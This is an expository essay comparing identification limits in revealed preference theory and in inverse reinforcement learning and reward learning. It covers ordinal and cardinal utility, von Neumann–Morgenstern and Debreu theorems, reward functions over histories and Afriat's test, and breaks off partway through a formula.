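# Identification limits in revealed preference theory and in reward learning

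## What identification means and how it fails

In econometrics and statistics, identification is the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would determine the value of a quantity. Often the data would not be enough. Suppose a commuter always picks coffee over tea and tea over water. An economist describes these preferences with a utility function, which gives preferred options higher numbers, and assigns 3 to coffee, 2 to tea and 1 to water. A colleague assigns 100, 2 and 1. Three drinks allow only four menus with more than one option (three pairs and the full set), and both functions predict the same choice from each, so no number of observed choices could distinguish them. Econometricians call functions observationally equivalent when they predict the same data of the kind collected.

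Still, the two functions seem to differ on how much better coffee is than tea. Either there is a fact here that choices from menus cannot reveal, or there is no such fact and the numbers mean nothing beyond the ranking. The same puzzle arises in machine learning, where researchers infer what a person wants from what the person does.

### Two fields with the same inference

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer behaviour on observable choices rather than on utility, which nobody can observe. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another, they reveal a preference for the bundle they bought. Later economists used this idea of revealed preference to work backwards from purchases to the utility functions that could have produced them.

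Machine learning researchers came to the problem because they needed reward functions to train agents. Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and a reward function gives each step of the agent's behaviour a number. For chess the function is easy to write: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. It is much less clear what to write for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the economic and machine learning work, Rawat and Rust (2026) borrow these two examples from earlier research on robots.

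In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell took behaviour as given, assumed it was optimal, and asked which reward function it was optimal for. They found that a large set of reward functions fit, a problem they called "degeneracy". To choose among them, they used a heuristic that favours a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. Other researchers later used comparisons instead of demonstrations. They show a person two stretches of behaviour, ask which is better, repeat this many times and fit a reward function to the answers. A reward model is a network that has learned from human or AI judgements to score another model's outputs.

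Economists mostly want the inferred function for counterfactuals, which are predictions of behaviour or welfare under conditions nobody has observed. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied too little for past data to show what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and then computed what the owners would do under other rates. They predicted that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol would make most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. In machine learning, the function more often serves to train or steer a system. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a route preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps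 trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Those recommendations require only that the function rank routes well on roads people already drive, which is a weaker requirement than in the Danish study, where the function must hold under a tax that no one in the data ever paid.

### What unlimited data would show

Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, defines identification in terms of a parameter θ, the knowable information φ, and a model. The parameter is what one wants to learn, and it may be a number or a whole function. The knowable information is everything one could learn from an unlimited amount of the type of data at hand. The model is the set of assumptions about how people behave and how the data are generated. The data identify θ if, given the model, only one value of θ is consistent with φ. If two different values are consistent with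 the same φ, they are observationally equivalent, and θ is not identified.

So whether utility is identified can be answered only once the data and the assumptions are specified. The question also comes before estimation, because if φ is compatible with two values of θ, no statistical procedure can reliably converge on the true one, however large the sample. Lewbel admits that the definition is somewhat circular, since it treats φ as knowable, which itself requires assumptions. Even a randomised experiment requires some, for instance that dropout does not depend on the outcome.

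Under partial identification, unlimited data narrow the candidates for θ to a set, called the identified set, but not to a single value. In Lewbel's example, a survey records the share of each household's budget spent on food. If the average is 30 percent, the average share for clothing must be between 0 and 70 percent, because budget shares cannot be negative and must add up to 100 percent. Surveying more households would make the 30 percent estimate more precise but would not narrow this range.

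Economists ran into the problem early, when studying supply and demand. Lewbel traces it to Philip Wright, who noticed in 1915 that an apparent upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve traced out by shifts in demand. In *A general theory of identification*, Basse and Bojinov (2020) credit the later term "identifiability" to Tjalling Koopmans. They distinguish identification, which concerns what can be learned from data, from inference, which concerns how to learn it.

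Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, asked the reader to imagine unlimited observations of price and quantity in a single market. Each observation is a point where a demand line crosses a supply line, and both lines shift at random. Koopmans then introduced a prankster who knows the true equations, mixes them in fixed proportions, and presents the mixtures as "demand" and "supply". Any data that satisfy the true equations also satisfy the mixtures.

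Suppose a price rise of 1 actually cuts demand by 1 and raises supply by 1. Averaging the two equations with two parts demand to one part supply gives a false demand equation, in which the same price rise cuts demand by only a third. Two parts demand to three parts supply gives a false supply equation, in which the price rise increases supply by only a fifth. Both false equations slope the right way, so checking the signs will not reveal the error. But a sales tax of 1 per unit reduces the quantity traded by one half under the true equations and by one eighth under the false ones, so a finance ministry with perfect records of the past could still underestimate the tax's effect by a factor of four.

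Demand can be identified if another variable, such as rainfall, affects the supply of the crop but has no direct effect on demand. A mixture of the supply and demand equations then can't be mistaken for the demand equation, because the mixture would include rainfall, which the model excludes from demand. This holds only if the model is right and rainfall does affect supply. Koopmans used examples like this to distinguish problems caused by the variability of finite samples from "the limits to which inference even from an infinite number of observations is subject", and econometrics has kept the distinction since.

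### Three kinds of limit

A sampling limit is uncertainty that shrinks as more data of the same kind arrive. A passenger who has taken a new bus for a week has only a rough idea of how often it runs late. Another month of rides will improve the estimate, and a year will largely settle it.

An identification limit is a limit on what one kind of data can reveal, however much of it is collected. Data of another kind, or a further assumption, can remove it. For example, a parent who steps on the bathroom scales holding a baby learns only their combined weight. Repeating this a thousand times gives the sum very precisely but reveals almost nothing about the baby's own weight. The parent can work that out by putting the baby down and weighing again, or by remembering their own weight.

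An identification limit is conceptual when the difference between two functions has no meaning under the theory in use, so no data could bear on it. For example, if two walkers argue over whether a path is *really* 5 kilometres or *really* 3.1 miles, no measurement will help them, because both figures describe the same distance. A different theory may give the difference between the functions a meaning.

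Our ignorance of someone's utility function can have three sources. The sample may be too small, this kind of data may never be enough, or the problem may be conceptual. "Statistical" is ambiguous because it can describe either of the first two. The second is an identification limit, and collecting more of the same data won't overcome it. We can't distinguish an identification limit from a conceptual problem using a single dataset, because in both cases two utility functions fit all the data, however much we collect.

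A recent result on reward models shows how easily a limit of the data can be mistaken for a convention. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response a mean score and a spread. Pairwise comparisons cannot identify either, because the predicted comparisons stay the same if the mean scores being compared all shift by the same amount, or if all the means and spreads are multiplied by the same positive number. Someone who had seen only comparisons might well conclude that the level of a score is meaningless. But the paper adds the probability that a single response clears each of two fixed thresholds, and this identifies both the mean and the spread. The level then measures how far a response is above or below the thresholds. The numbers assigned to the thresholds are still conventional, as 0 and 100 are for the freezing and boiling points of water.

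### Normalisations

When many functions are equivalent, researchers usually pick one by convention, for example by setting the lowest value to 0 or giving the option "none of these" a utility of 0. A value fixed this way is called a normalisation. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) has a typical example. Behaviour in its model depends only on the differences between the values of the available actions in each situation, so many rewards fit, and a constraint selects one of them. The selected reward is convenient to use, but the data can't show that it is the one the person actually has.

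Lewbel calls a normalisation "free" when it doesn't affect anything of interest, which depends on how the results are used. Suppose a survey asks people if they would pay more than a certain number of dollars for a product, and an analyst fits a score to the answers. The units of the score don't matter if the analyst only wants to predict yes or no, but if the score is supposed to be the number of dollars people would pay, choosing its units arbitrarily gives the wrong amount.

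Another of Lewbel's examples has misled people more often. In a one-off choice among cars, setting the utility of buying none to zero is harmless, because only differences in utility affect the choice. In a model of choices over many years, the same step assumes something about preferences, namely that going without a car is equally good in every period. That assumption is doubtful, since going without a car may be worse in the year a first child arrives, and it changes what the model predicts.

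### Choice over time: a small example

Both literatures describe sequential choice with a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state after each action, a reward function and a discount factor between 0 and 1.

Take a household robot that can be in the hall or in the kitchen, and can stay where it is or move. A move always works, so the transition probabilities are all 0 or 1. Each step in the kitchen earns 1 and each step in the hall earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward counts for nine tenths as much if it comes one step later, and the total the robot maximises is

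r₀ + 0.9 r₁ + 0.9² r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward at the next step, and so on. Staying in the kitchen for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. Starting in the hall and moving at once is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and dawdling for one step first is worth 8.1. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The best policy here is to go to the kitchen and stay there.

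An observer who sees only that policy and tries to work out the reward will find many that explain it. The reward could be 0 in the hall and 1 in the kitchen, but it could also be 0 and 100, or 5 and 6. It could even be 0 in both rooms, since every policy is then equally good, including going to the kitchen.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sorted these failures by whether experiments could cure them. Some are a matter of units. Multiplying every reward by a positive number rescales all totals alike, and adding a constant to every state adds the same amount to the total whatever the agent does. On this view rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) in four states and rewards of (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) are the same incentives written twice: subtract 1 and divide by 3. Amin and Singh call this *representational* unidentifiability, and it is a conceptual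 limit in the sense above. (The part about constants needs a process that never ends, as theirs does not. If the robot could switch itself off, a bonus for every step would be a reason to keep running.)

The failures they call *experimental* are identification limits. Suppose the house also has a garden, reached from the kitchen through a locked door. The robot goes to the kitchen and stays there whether a step in the garden is worth 0 or 5, so no amount of watching will show which value is correct. If the observer unlocks the door, the robot will go into the garden only if a step there is worth 5.

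That experiment shows only whether the garden is worth more than the kitchen. A more informative one replaces the door with a chute that drops the robot in the garden for good with probability *p* and in the hall for good otherwise. A robot with rewards of 0, 1 and 5 for hall, kitchen and garden takes the chute when *p* is above one fifth and stays in the kitchen when it is below. By repeatedly halving the interval that contains this threshold, the observer can find, as precisely as they like, that the kitchen's reward is one fifth of the way from the hall's to the garden's. More generally, Amin and Singh prove that a learner who can set the transition probabilities at will can recover the whole reward function, up to units, in a small (logarithmic) number of experiments.

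The all-zero reward is hard to classify this way. Amin and Singh treat it as a representation problem because no sequence of experiments can exclude it. But by their own definition, two rewards are equivalent only if they make the same policies best in every environment. The zero reward makes every policy best, so it is not equivalent to a reward that favours the kitchen. It can also be ruled out by assuming that agents choose at random when they are indifferent, since a robot that has gone to the kitchen a thousand times in a row is then not indifferent. The zero reward is therefore an identification limit, but ruling it out requires an assumption about behaviour rather than another environment.

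### How much ambiguity a use can bear

An observer who doesn't plan to unlock the garden door has little reason to care what the garden is worth. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a general test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

A data source divides the possible reward functions into groups whose members would all generate exactly the same data, and an application divides them into groups whose members would all lead to the same result. The data are sufficient for the application when every data group fits inside a single application group. If a data group contains members of two application groups, the learner may settle on a reward function that fits the data perfectly but gives the wrong result. Formally, if f(R) is the data that reward function R would generate and g(R) is the result one wants to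 compute from R, the data suffice when f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

With the door locked, the robot behaves the same whether the garden is worth 0 or 5, so its behaviour puts "garden 0" and "garden 5" in one group. This ambiguity doesn't matter when programming a second robot for the same locked house, because both values lead to the same program. For a house with the door open, the two values belong in different groups, so the same data is not enough to program a robot.

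This is the usual notion of identification applied to the right object. Basse and Bojinov likewise define one map from the possible states of the world to what we observe, and another from those states to what we want to know. They count what we want to know as identified when every state compatible with the observations gives it the same value. Identification can therefore depend on which value we happen to observe. The square of a number does not in general reveal the number, because the sign is lost, but a square of 0 does. Under this definition, a reward function can be unidentified while the best policy, which is all that many users want from it, is identified.

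If an intermediate quantity is too ambiguous for an application, anything calculated from it is too, so later processing cannot recover the missing information. Combining two data sources that are ambiguous in different ways leaves less ambiguity than using either alone. Skalse and colleagues find that most data sources are good enough for the most common application, finding a best policy for the environment the data came from, though noiseless comparisons are a notable exception. Much of what the data leave undetermined, including the changes to a reward known as potential shaping, does not affect which behaviour is best. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) later uses the same procedure. It first describes the class of rewards that would produce the same comparisons, then examines which guarantees hold across that class.

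The most worrying result from Skalse and colleagues holds even with unlimited data and people who choose exactly as the model says, though they grant that real demonstrators rarely do. It concerns rewards that may depend on where an action leads as well as on the action, and data that fix only the average reward of each action. Suppose an action leads to the kitchen half the time and to the garden half the time, and the data fix its average reward at 1. The kitchen and garden could be worth 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or −98 and 100, respectively. All three rewards fit the old environment perfectly. But if the chance of reaching the kitchen rises to nine in ten, the action's average reward becomes 1, 1.8 or −78.2, depending on which reward was learned. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities differ, the learned reward can imply any average value in the new environment.

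## Ordinal utility: what an order of preference leaves open

The commuter's choices among coffee, tea and water fixed only the order of three utility numbers. Economists call a utility function ordinal when only the ranking of its numbers is meaningful, and cardinal when the relative size of the differences is meaningful too. Most of consumer theory needs only a ranking, but a ranking is not enough for arithmetic on the numbers, such as averaging them over risky outcomes, adding them up across people, or summing them over time as with a reward function.

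### When numbers can represent a ranking

A ≽ B means that a person likes A at least as much as B. A utility function u represents the person's ranking if u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. Such a function exists for a ranking of three drinks, but may not when there are infinitely many options. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu gave conditions under which one exists in the infinite case.

Debreu proved that a continuous utility function represents a person's preference ranking if the ranking and the set of options meet certain conditions. The ranking must be complete, so that the person can compare any two options, and transitive, so that liking A at least as much as B and B at least as much as C means liking A at least as much as C. It must also be continuous, which means that if A is better than B, then anything close enough to A is better than anything close enough to B. The set of options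 must be connected (all in one piece) and separable (some countable list contains options as close as you like to any given option). The set of all baskets of goods, in any quantities, is both connected and separable.

Continuity is the easiest condition to overlook. Suppose a parent ranks car seats by safety and uses comfort only to break ties. A seat with safety 5 and comfort 0 ranks below one with safety 5 and comfort 1, but above one with safety 4.999 and comfort 1. This ranking is complete and transitive, yet no utility function represents it. At each level of safety, the function would have to leave a gap between its values for comfort 0 and comfort 1. Gaps for different safety levels could not overlap, so each would contain a fraction that no other gap contains. But there are more safety levels than fractions, so the gaps cannot all fit on the number line.

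When a utility function does exist, many others exist too. If u represents a ranking and f is any strictly increasing function, then f(u) also represents it, since f keeps larger numbers larger. Conversely, if u and v represent the same ranking, they tie the same pairs of options and order the rest the same way, so v is a strictly increasing function of u. The ranking therefore determines utility only up to a monotone transformation (a relabelling that keeps the order).

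Suppose Rosa's utility for x pounds is √x and Tom's is x². Both prefer more money to less, so they make the same choice from every menu of sure amounts. But the first 50 pounds add about 7.1 to Rosa's utility and the next 50 add about 2.9, while for Tom the first 50 add 2,500 and the next 50 add 7,500. Marginal utility, the extra utility from one more pound, falls for Rosa and rises for Tom, but choices among sure amounts cannot reveal this difference.

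Relabelling utilities while keeping their order doesn't change the rate at which a person would trade one good for another. Suppose a shopper's utility for x cartons of juice and y packets of biscuits is xy. Someone with 2 cartons and 6 packets will trade small amounts at a rate of 3 packets per carton. Squaring the function or taking its square root doesn't change that rate, because the same baskets remain tied. Choices can therefore reveal the rate, but not how much better off a trade makes the person.

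### What changes with risk

Suppose Rosa and Tom can each choose either 30 pounds for sure or an even chance of 0 or 100 pounds, and each maximises average utility. Rosa's utility is the square root of the amount, so she compares √30, about 5.5, with an average of 5 and takes the 30 pounds. Tom's utility is the square of the amount, so he compares 900 with an average of 5,000 and gambles. The two utility functions predict different choices here, even though they predict the same choices among sure amounts.

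John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s when a person's choices among lotteries fit this pattern. A lottery here is any set of outcomes with known probabilities. Their theorem has four conditions, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, restate for reinforcement learning. Completeness and transitivity are as before, but now apply to lotteries. Independence means that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C, whatever C is and however the coin is weighted. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. A person meets these conditions if and only if some utility function u makes them rank every lottery by its expected utility

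p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

where each outcome xᵢ has probability pᵢ.

This u is unique up to scale and origin, so the only other functions that work have the form a·u + b, with a > 0. Setting the utility of 0 pounds to 0 and that of 100 pounds to 1 fixes both the scale and the origin. The utility of 30 pounds is then the probability of winning 100 pounds, rather than nothing, that makes a gamble exactly as good to the person as 30 pounds for sure. This probability is about 55 percent for Rosa and 9 percent for Tom. Amin and Singh's chute served the same purpose for the household robot.

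The independence axiom rules out some goals that look sensible. Suppose a courier firm wants to deliver as many parcels as possible while keeping expected damage to at most 1 parcel a day. Plan A delivers 5 and damages none. Plan B delivers 8 but damages 2, which breaks the limit, so the firm prefers A. Now suppose the firm flips a coin and carries out its plan only if the coin lands heads, staying at home otherwise. Plan B then averages 4 deliveries and 1 damaged parcel, which is within the limit, while plan A averages only 2.5 deliveries. The firm now prefers B, so no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function can represent its preferences. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal for agents that maximise one reward subject to a limit on another.

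### Whether risky choice measures strength of preference

When options involve risk, comparisons between differences in preference can be defined in terms of choice. Bowling and colleagues point out that A beats B by as much as C beats D when the person is indifferent between an even chance of A or D and an even chance of B or C. Rosa is indifferent between 25 pounds for sure and an even chance of 100 pounds or nothing, so for her 100 beats 25 by as much as 25 beats 0 in this sense. This does not necessarily show how strongly she prefers each amount.

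In *Classic and Current Notions of "Measurable Utility"* (1954), Daniel Ellsberg warned against treating von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility index as a measure of satisfaction. Earlier economists had wanted to measure satisfaction, including how much more of it one thing gives than another, whereas the index predicts choices among gambles. Both quantities may be measurable up to scale and origin, but different operations measure them, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't guarantee that they agree.

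Suppose Rosa enjoys every pound as much as the last but hates uncertainty, while her neighbour doesn't mind uncertainty but enjoys each extra pound less. They could make identical choices from every set of lotteries. The theorem would then assign both the same square-root utility function, and observing more lottery choices would not distinguish them.

Utility is unique up to scale and origin only if we require that lotteries be ranked by their average utility. If expected utility represents someone's choices, so does its cube, because it puts all the lotteries in the same order. Using the average is a convenient choice of form. Anyone who wants to read differences in utility as strengths of preference needs a further argument, perhaps that a sensible person weighs a chance of gain by how much the gain matters to them. That argument is plausible for someone with no particular feelings about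 risk, but much weaker for Rosa.

Wakker (2022), in *Transforming Ordinal Riskless Utility into Cardinal Risky Utility*, found a practical case of the confusion. Chung, Glimcher and Tymula (2019) observed how consumers chose between bundles of goods and how they chose under risk. They assumed a cardinal utility function for each kind of choice, and the two functions were inconsistent. Wakker showed that the conflict disappears if the function for the riskless choices is only ordinal, because a single utility function can then account for both kinds of choice.

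Suppose a person's choices between baskets of juice and biscuits fit the function xy, which assigns 4 to two of each, 16 to four of each and 0 to nothing. If these numbers were cardinal, the person should prefer an even chance of four of each or nothing, which averages 8, to two of each for sure. Suppose they are instead indifferent. The function √(xy) ranks the baskets in the same order but assigns them 2, 4 and 0, so the gamble also averages 2, which fits the indifference. Relabelling cannot help if the rankings themselves conflict, as they would if the gambles implied that 1 carton and 5 packets beat 2 cartons and 3 packets while the choices between baskets implied the opposite.

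Some researchers try to measure strength of preference without using risk. Caldini (2023), in *On the notion of measurable utility on a connected and separable topological space*, assumes that people can rank differences between options as well as the options themselves. For example, they can judge whether moving from tea to coffee is a bigger improvement than moving from water to tea. With suitable axioms, these judgements yield a cardinal utility function. *Ordinal Intensity-Efficient Allocations* (2020) uses information about intensity to assign indivisible items to people when no money can change hands. It leaves out preferences over lotteries because attitudes to risk could distort the intensities. Economists who take a preference to be a pattern of choice will accept such judgements less readily than those who take it to be a state of mind.

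### Cardinal numbers without gambles

Choices other than gambles can also fix the spacing of utilities. In *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960), Debreu derived cardinal utility in three situations: when the options are risky, when the person's choices vary at random, and when an option consists of independent parts. Random choice matters most for pairwise comparisons, where the frequency of each answer indicates how large the difference in utility is. Reward functions depend mainly on the case of independent parts.

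Suppose a traveller chooses between holidays, each with some number of nights by the sea and possibly a concert ticket. The traveller is indifferent between 1 night with the ticket and 2 nights without it, and also between 2 nights with the ticket and 4 nights without it. If the value of a holiday is the value of the nights plus the value of the ticket, then going from 1 night to 2 adds as much value as the ticket, and so does going from 2 nights to 4. We can therefore infer that the two increases are equal without using gambles. Values of 0, 1 and 2 for 1, 2 and 4 nights fit these preferences, as do any other three equally spaced values in the same order.

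A utility function is additively separable if it is a sum of utilities for the separate parts of an option. When at least three parts matter, Debreu's main condition for a ranking to have such a function is that the ranking over any group of parts, with the other parts held fixed, does not depend on the levels at which they are fixed. (The condition is more complicated with only two parts.) All the additively separable functions that represent a given ranking differ only in scale and origin. As with risk, this uniqueness comes from the ranking together with the form of the function. The traveller's ranking also fits a product in which a ticket doubles the number of nights, giving 2 for each of the first pair of holidays and 4 for each of the second.

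Michael Mandler's *Cardinality versus Ordinality* (2006) examines cases between a bare ranking and a full cardinal scale. It describes a person by a set of utility functions instead of a single one. For money, the ordinal set contains every increasing function, including √x and x². A cardinal set contains one function and its changes of scale and origin, such as every a√x + b with a > 0. An intermediate set contains every increasing function that is concave, which means that each extra pound adds no more utility than the pound before. This set includes √x and x but excludes x². Assuming concavity restricts the direction in which marginal utility can change, but not the rate.

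Mandler (2001), in *Compromises Between Cardinality and Ordinality in Preference Theory and Social Choice*, shows that diminishing marginal utility justifies utilitarian recommendations on redistribution without the stronger assumption of cardinality. Suppose a government divides 100 pounds between two people who share the same utility function. If the function is concave, an equal split gives a total utility at least as high as any other split. If utility were instead the square of the pounds received, giving everything to one person would produce a total of 10,000, compared with 5,000 for an equal split.

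But suppose redistribution wastes money, and the choice is between giving two people 36 pounds each and giving one of them 100 pounds and the other nothing. The equal division gives the higher total utility if utility is √x (12 against 10), but the lower total if it is x (72 against 100). Both functions are concave, so the intermediate assumption of concavity can't settle this case. It is also easy to assume more than intended. Mandler finds that one well-known explanation of why people like mixtures of goods was proposed as an ordinal theory but relies on cardinal utilities.

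### Adding up different people's utilities

The redistribution example assumed that both people had the same utility function, but their choices don't show that. Suppose Rosa and Tom must decide together between a day at the lake and a day at the museum. Rosa's utilities are 1 for the lake and 0 for the museum, and Tom's are 0 and 2. The museum has the higher total, 2 to 1. Multiplying Rosa's numbers by 10 changes none of her choices, including those under risk, but the lake then has the higher total, 10 to 2.

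The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not fix the scale of each person's utilities, and the total depends on that scale. The theorem does not fix the origin either, but this does not affect which total is larger, since adding a constant to Rosa's utilities raises both totals equally. Comparing the totals therefore requires a common unit, which the theorem does not provide. Setting each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1 would supply one, but it would also assume that everybody has the same amount at stake. That could easily be false if Tom is mildly bored by lakes and Rosa is terrified of museums.

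Economists have sorted utility functions by how much comparison between people they allow. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Weighted Utilitarianism*, quote a textbook verdict that theorems about preferences justify only two of these classes, ordinal and cardinal utilities, both without comparisons between people. They also report a general perception that stronger assumptions are demanding and have little to do with revealed preference. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) blames Samuelson's insistence on observable choice for leaving economists without an accepted language for richer information about utility. It says the same insistence led most of them to see Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, on the difficulty of combining individual rankings into a social one, as a disturbing paradox. This encouraged many of them to regard theoretical work on social welfare and social choice as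 a dead end.

Group preferences may supply some of the cardinal information that an individual's order of preference leaves open. In *Cardinality and Utilitarianism through Social Interactions*, Alon and Lehrer (2026) start with the preferences of every individual and group in a society, and give axioms that relate each group's preferences to those of its subgroups. From these they derive, rather than assume, a cardinal utility function for each individual, and show that each group ranks options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. A person's weight may vary from group to group, but with one more axiom and a mild technical condition, it is the same in all of them.

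This is possible in much the same way that the traveller's ticket could be used to measure nights by the sea. Suppose Rosa and Tom as a pair are indifferent between two plans, and moving from one to the other makes Rosa worse off and Tom better off. Tom's weighted gain must then equal Rosa's weighted loss, so the pair's ranking contains information that neither person's ranking has. In an earlier presentation of the work, Alon (2021) noted that social interactions determine some of the comparisons between people but not all of them. The weights describe how groups trade their members' interests against each other, so a group that always gives way to its loudest member would give that member a large weight whatever anybody felt.

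### Why a reward function is not an ordinal utility

A reward function gives numbers to steps, much as a utility function gives numbers to options, but changing the rewards can alter an agent's choices even if the rewards keep the same order. Suppose one course of action earns 2 and then 2, and another earns 0 and then 3. Without discounting, the totals are 4 and 3, so the agent chooses the first. Squaring each reward preserves the order of the rewards but makes the totals 8 and 9, so the agent switches to the second. The agent also switches with a discount factor of 0.9, where the totals are 3.8 and 2.7 before squaring and 7.6 and 8.1 after.

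An agent that maximises a sum of rewards ranks whole histories, which are complete sequences of steps, and that ranking is the counterpart of a shopper's ordinal preference over baskets. The reward for each step is one term in the sum, so the relative sizes of rewards matter even in a world without risk. For example, if three kinds of step have rewards of 0, 2 and 3, a steady course of two steps worth 2 each has a total of 4, while a course with one step worth 3 and one worth 0 has a total of 3. Squaring the totals preserves this ranking, since 16 is still greater than 9. Squaring the rewards reverses it, because the steady course then totals 8 and the other totals 9. If the agent can follow either course and picks the steady one, an observer can therefore rule out 0, 4 and 9 as the rewards for the three kinds of step.

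A ranking of histories doesn't always come from a sum of step-by-step rewards, though. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to lotteries over finitely many histories. If the preferences satisfy the axioms, one can represent them with a function that gives each whole history a number. Bowling and colleagues note that one can always divide this number among the steps by setting each step's reward to the utility that step adds to the history so far. Such a reward may depend on everything that has happened, whereas the rewards of a Markov decision process depend only on the current step.

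Someone who likes variety wants curry on Tuesday if they had pizza on Monday, and pizza if they had curry. A utility function over two-day menus can represent this preference by assigning 1 to the mixed menus and 0 to the repeats. No fixed pair of rewards for pizza and curry can represent it, because the better meal on Tuesday depends on what Monday's was. A reward function could represent it if today's state included yesterday's meal.

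Bowling and colleagues identify the extra condition that rules such cases out. Putting the same step in front of two histories must multiply the difference in utility between them by a factor, called the discount, that may depend on the step but not on the histories. When the discount is 1, a person facing an even chance of either history doesn't care which of them gets the extra step. With this condition and the four earlier ones, the utility of a history equals the reward of its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives a related result. Preferences that ignore the past yield a reward for each step and a factor that multiplies the utility of what follows, but an ordinary sum of rewards requires a stronger condition.

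In Bowling and colleagues' theorem, the rewards are unique up to multiplication by a positive constant. Their zero point is also fixed, because the theorem covers comparisons between histories of different lengths and an empty history has utility 0. Adding 1 to every reward would shift preferences toward longer histories.

The theorem gives a stronger result than reward learning can usually count on, because it assumes that steps can follow each other in any order. Debreu's additive theorem similarly assumes that any value of one part can go with any value of another. In a Markov decision process, each step must begin in the state where the last one ended, so reward can move between neighbouring steps without changing which history is better. Skalse and colleagues show that preferences over lotteries of histories that begin in possible initial states determine the reward up to scale, this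 kind of shifting (a form of potential shaping), and arbitrary changes to steps that can never occur.

Skalse and colleagues also consider an error-free ranking of all possible histories, including partial ones, but without lotteries. This ranking guarantees less information about the rewards, and how much it reveals depends on the environment. In the best case it determines the rewards of possible steps up to scale, and in the worst case it determines only their order and which of them are zero.

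Even a perfect ranking of histories may not be enough to choose a policy when actions have uncertain results. Suppose a robot can choose between an action that is certain to lead to the middle-ranked of three histories and one that leads to the best or the worst with equal chance. Under the same ranking, the robot should gamble if the histories are worth 0, 30 and 100, but not if they are worth 0, 60 and 100.

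## Purchases: testing whether any utility function fits the data

The theorems of Debreu and of von Neumann and Morgenstern start from a person's ranking and show which numbers represent it. An economist studying purchases sees only prices and the quantities somebody bought, and there may be no consistent ranking behind them. Sydney Afriat found a way to check in 1967. A finite list of purchases fits some well-behaved utility function if and only if it contains no cycle of a certain kind. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys this theorem and the results built on it.

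### Direct and indirect revealed preference

When rice costs 1 pound a kilo and lentils cost 2, a shopper buys 6 kilos of rice and 2 of lentils, written (6, 2), and spends 10 pounds. When rice costs 2 and lentils cost 1, the same shopper buys (3, 3) and spends 9. At the earlier prices (3, 3) would also have cost 9 pounds, so the shopper could have afforded it but chose (6, 2). Economists say that (6, 2) is directly revealed preferred to (3, 3). The later trip does not reveal the opposite preference, because (6, 2) would then have cost 14 pounds, more than the shopper spent.

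The preference is strict because (3, 3) would have left a pound unspent. If (3, 3) had been just as good as (6, 2), the shopper could have used that pound to buy a basket better than either. This reasoning assumes that every basket has a better one close by, which economists call local non-satiation. The theory needs some assumption of this sort because, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a constant utility function would otherwise fit any purchases, much as a reward of zero fits anything the household robot does.

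One basket is indirectly revealed preferred to another when a chain of direct comparisons links them. Chains matter because purchases can be inconsistent even when no two of them conflict. Take a shopper who always buys a kilo of the cheapest food and a kilo of the dearest:

| Week | Price of rice, lentils, oats | Bought for 4 pounds | Available for 3 pounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | rice and oats | rice and lentils |
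| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | rice and lentils | lentils and oats |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | lentils and oats | rice and oats |

Any two of these weeks are consistent with each other. In week 2, for instance, rice and oats would have cost 5 pounds, so buying rice and lentils that week doesn't contradict week 1. But all three weeks together form a cycle, with rice and oats ranked above rice and lentils, rice and lentils above lentils and oats, and lentils and oats above rice and oats.

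The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out every chain of purchases, however long, that leads from a basket back to itself and includes a strict preference. When there are only two goods, checking every pair of purchases is enough to test GARP.

### Afriat's theorem

A shopper who maximises a locally non-satiated utility function can't violate GARP, because a violation is a cycle of revealed preferences that would make some basket strictly better than itself. Afriat proved the converse, which is much less obvious. If a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, there is a utility function that fits it and is continuous, strictly increasing (more of any good is better) and concave (the utility of a mixture of two baskets is at least the correspondingly weighted average of their utilities).

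The construction begins by looking for numbers that satisfy the Afriat inequalities. For every pair of purchases s and t,

Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ (pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ)

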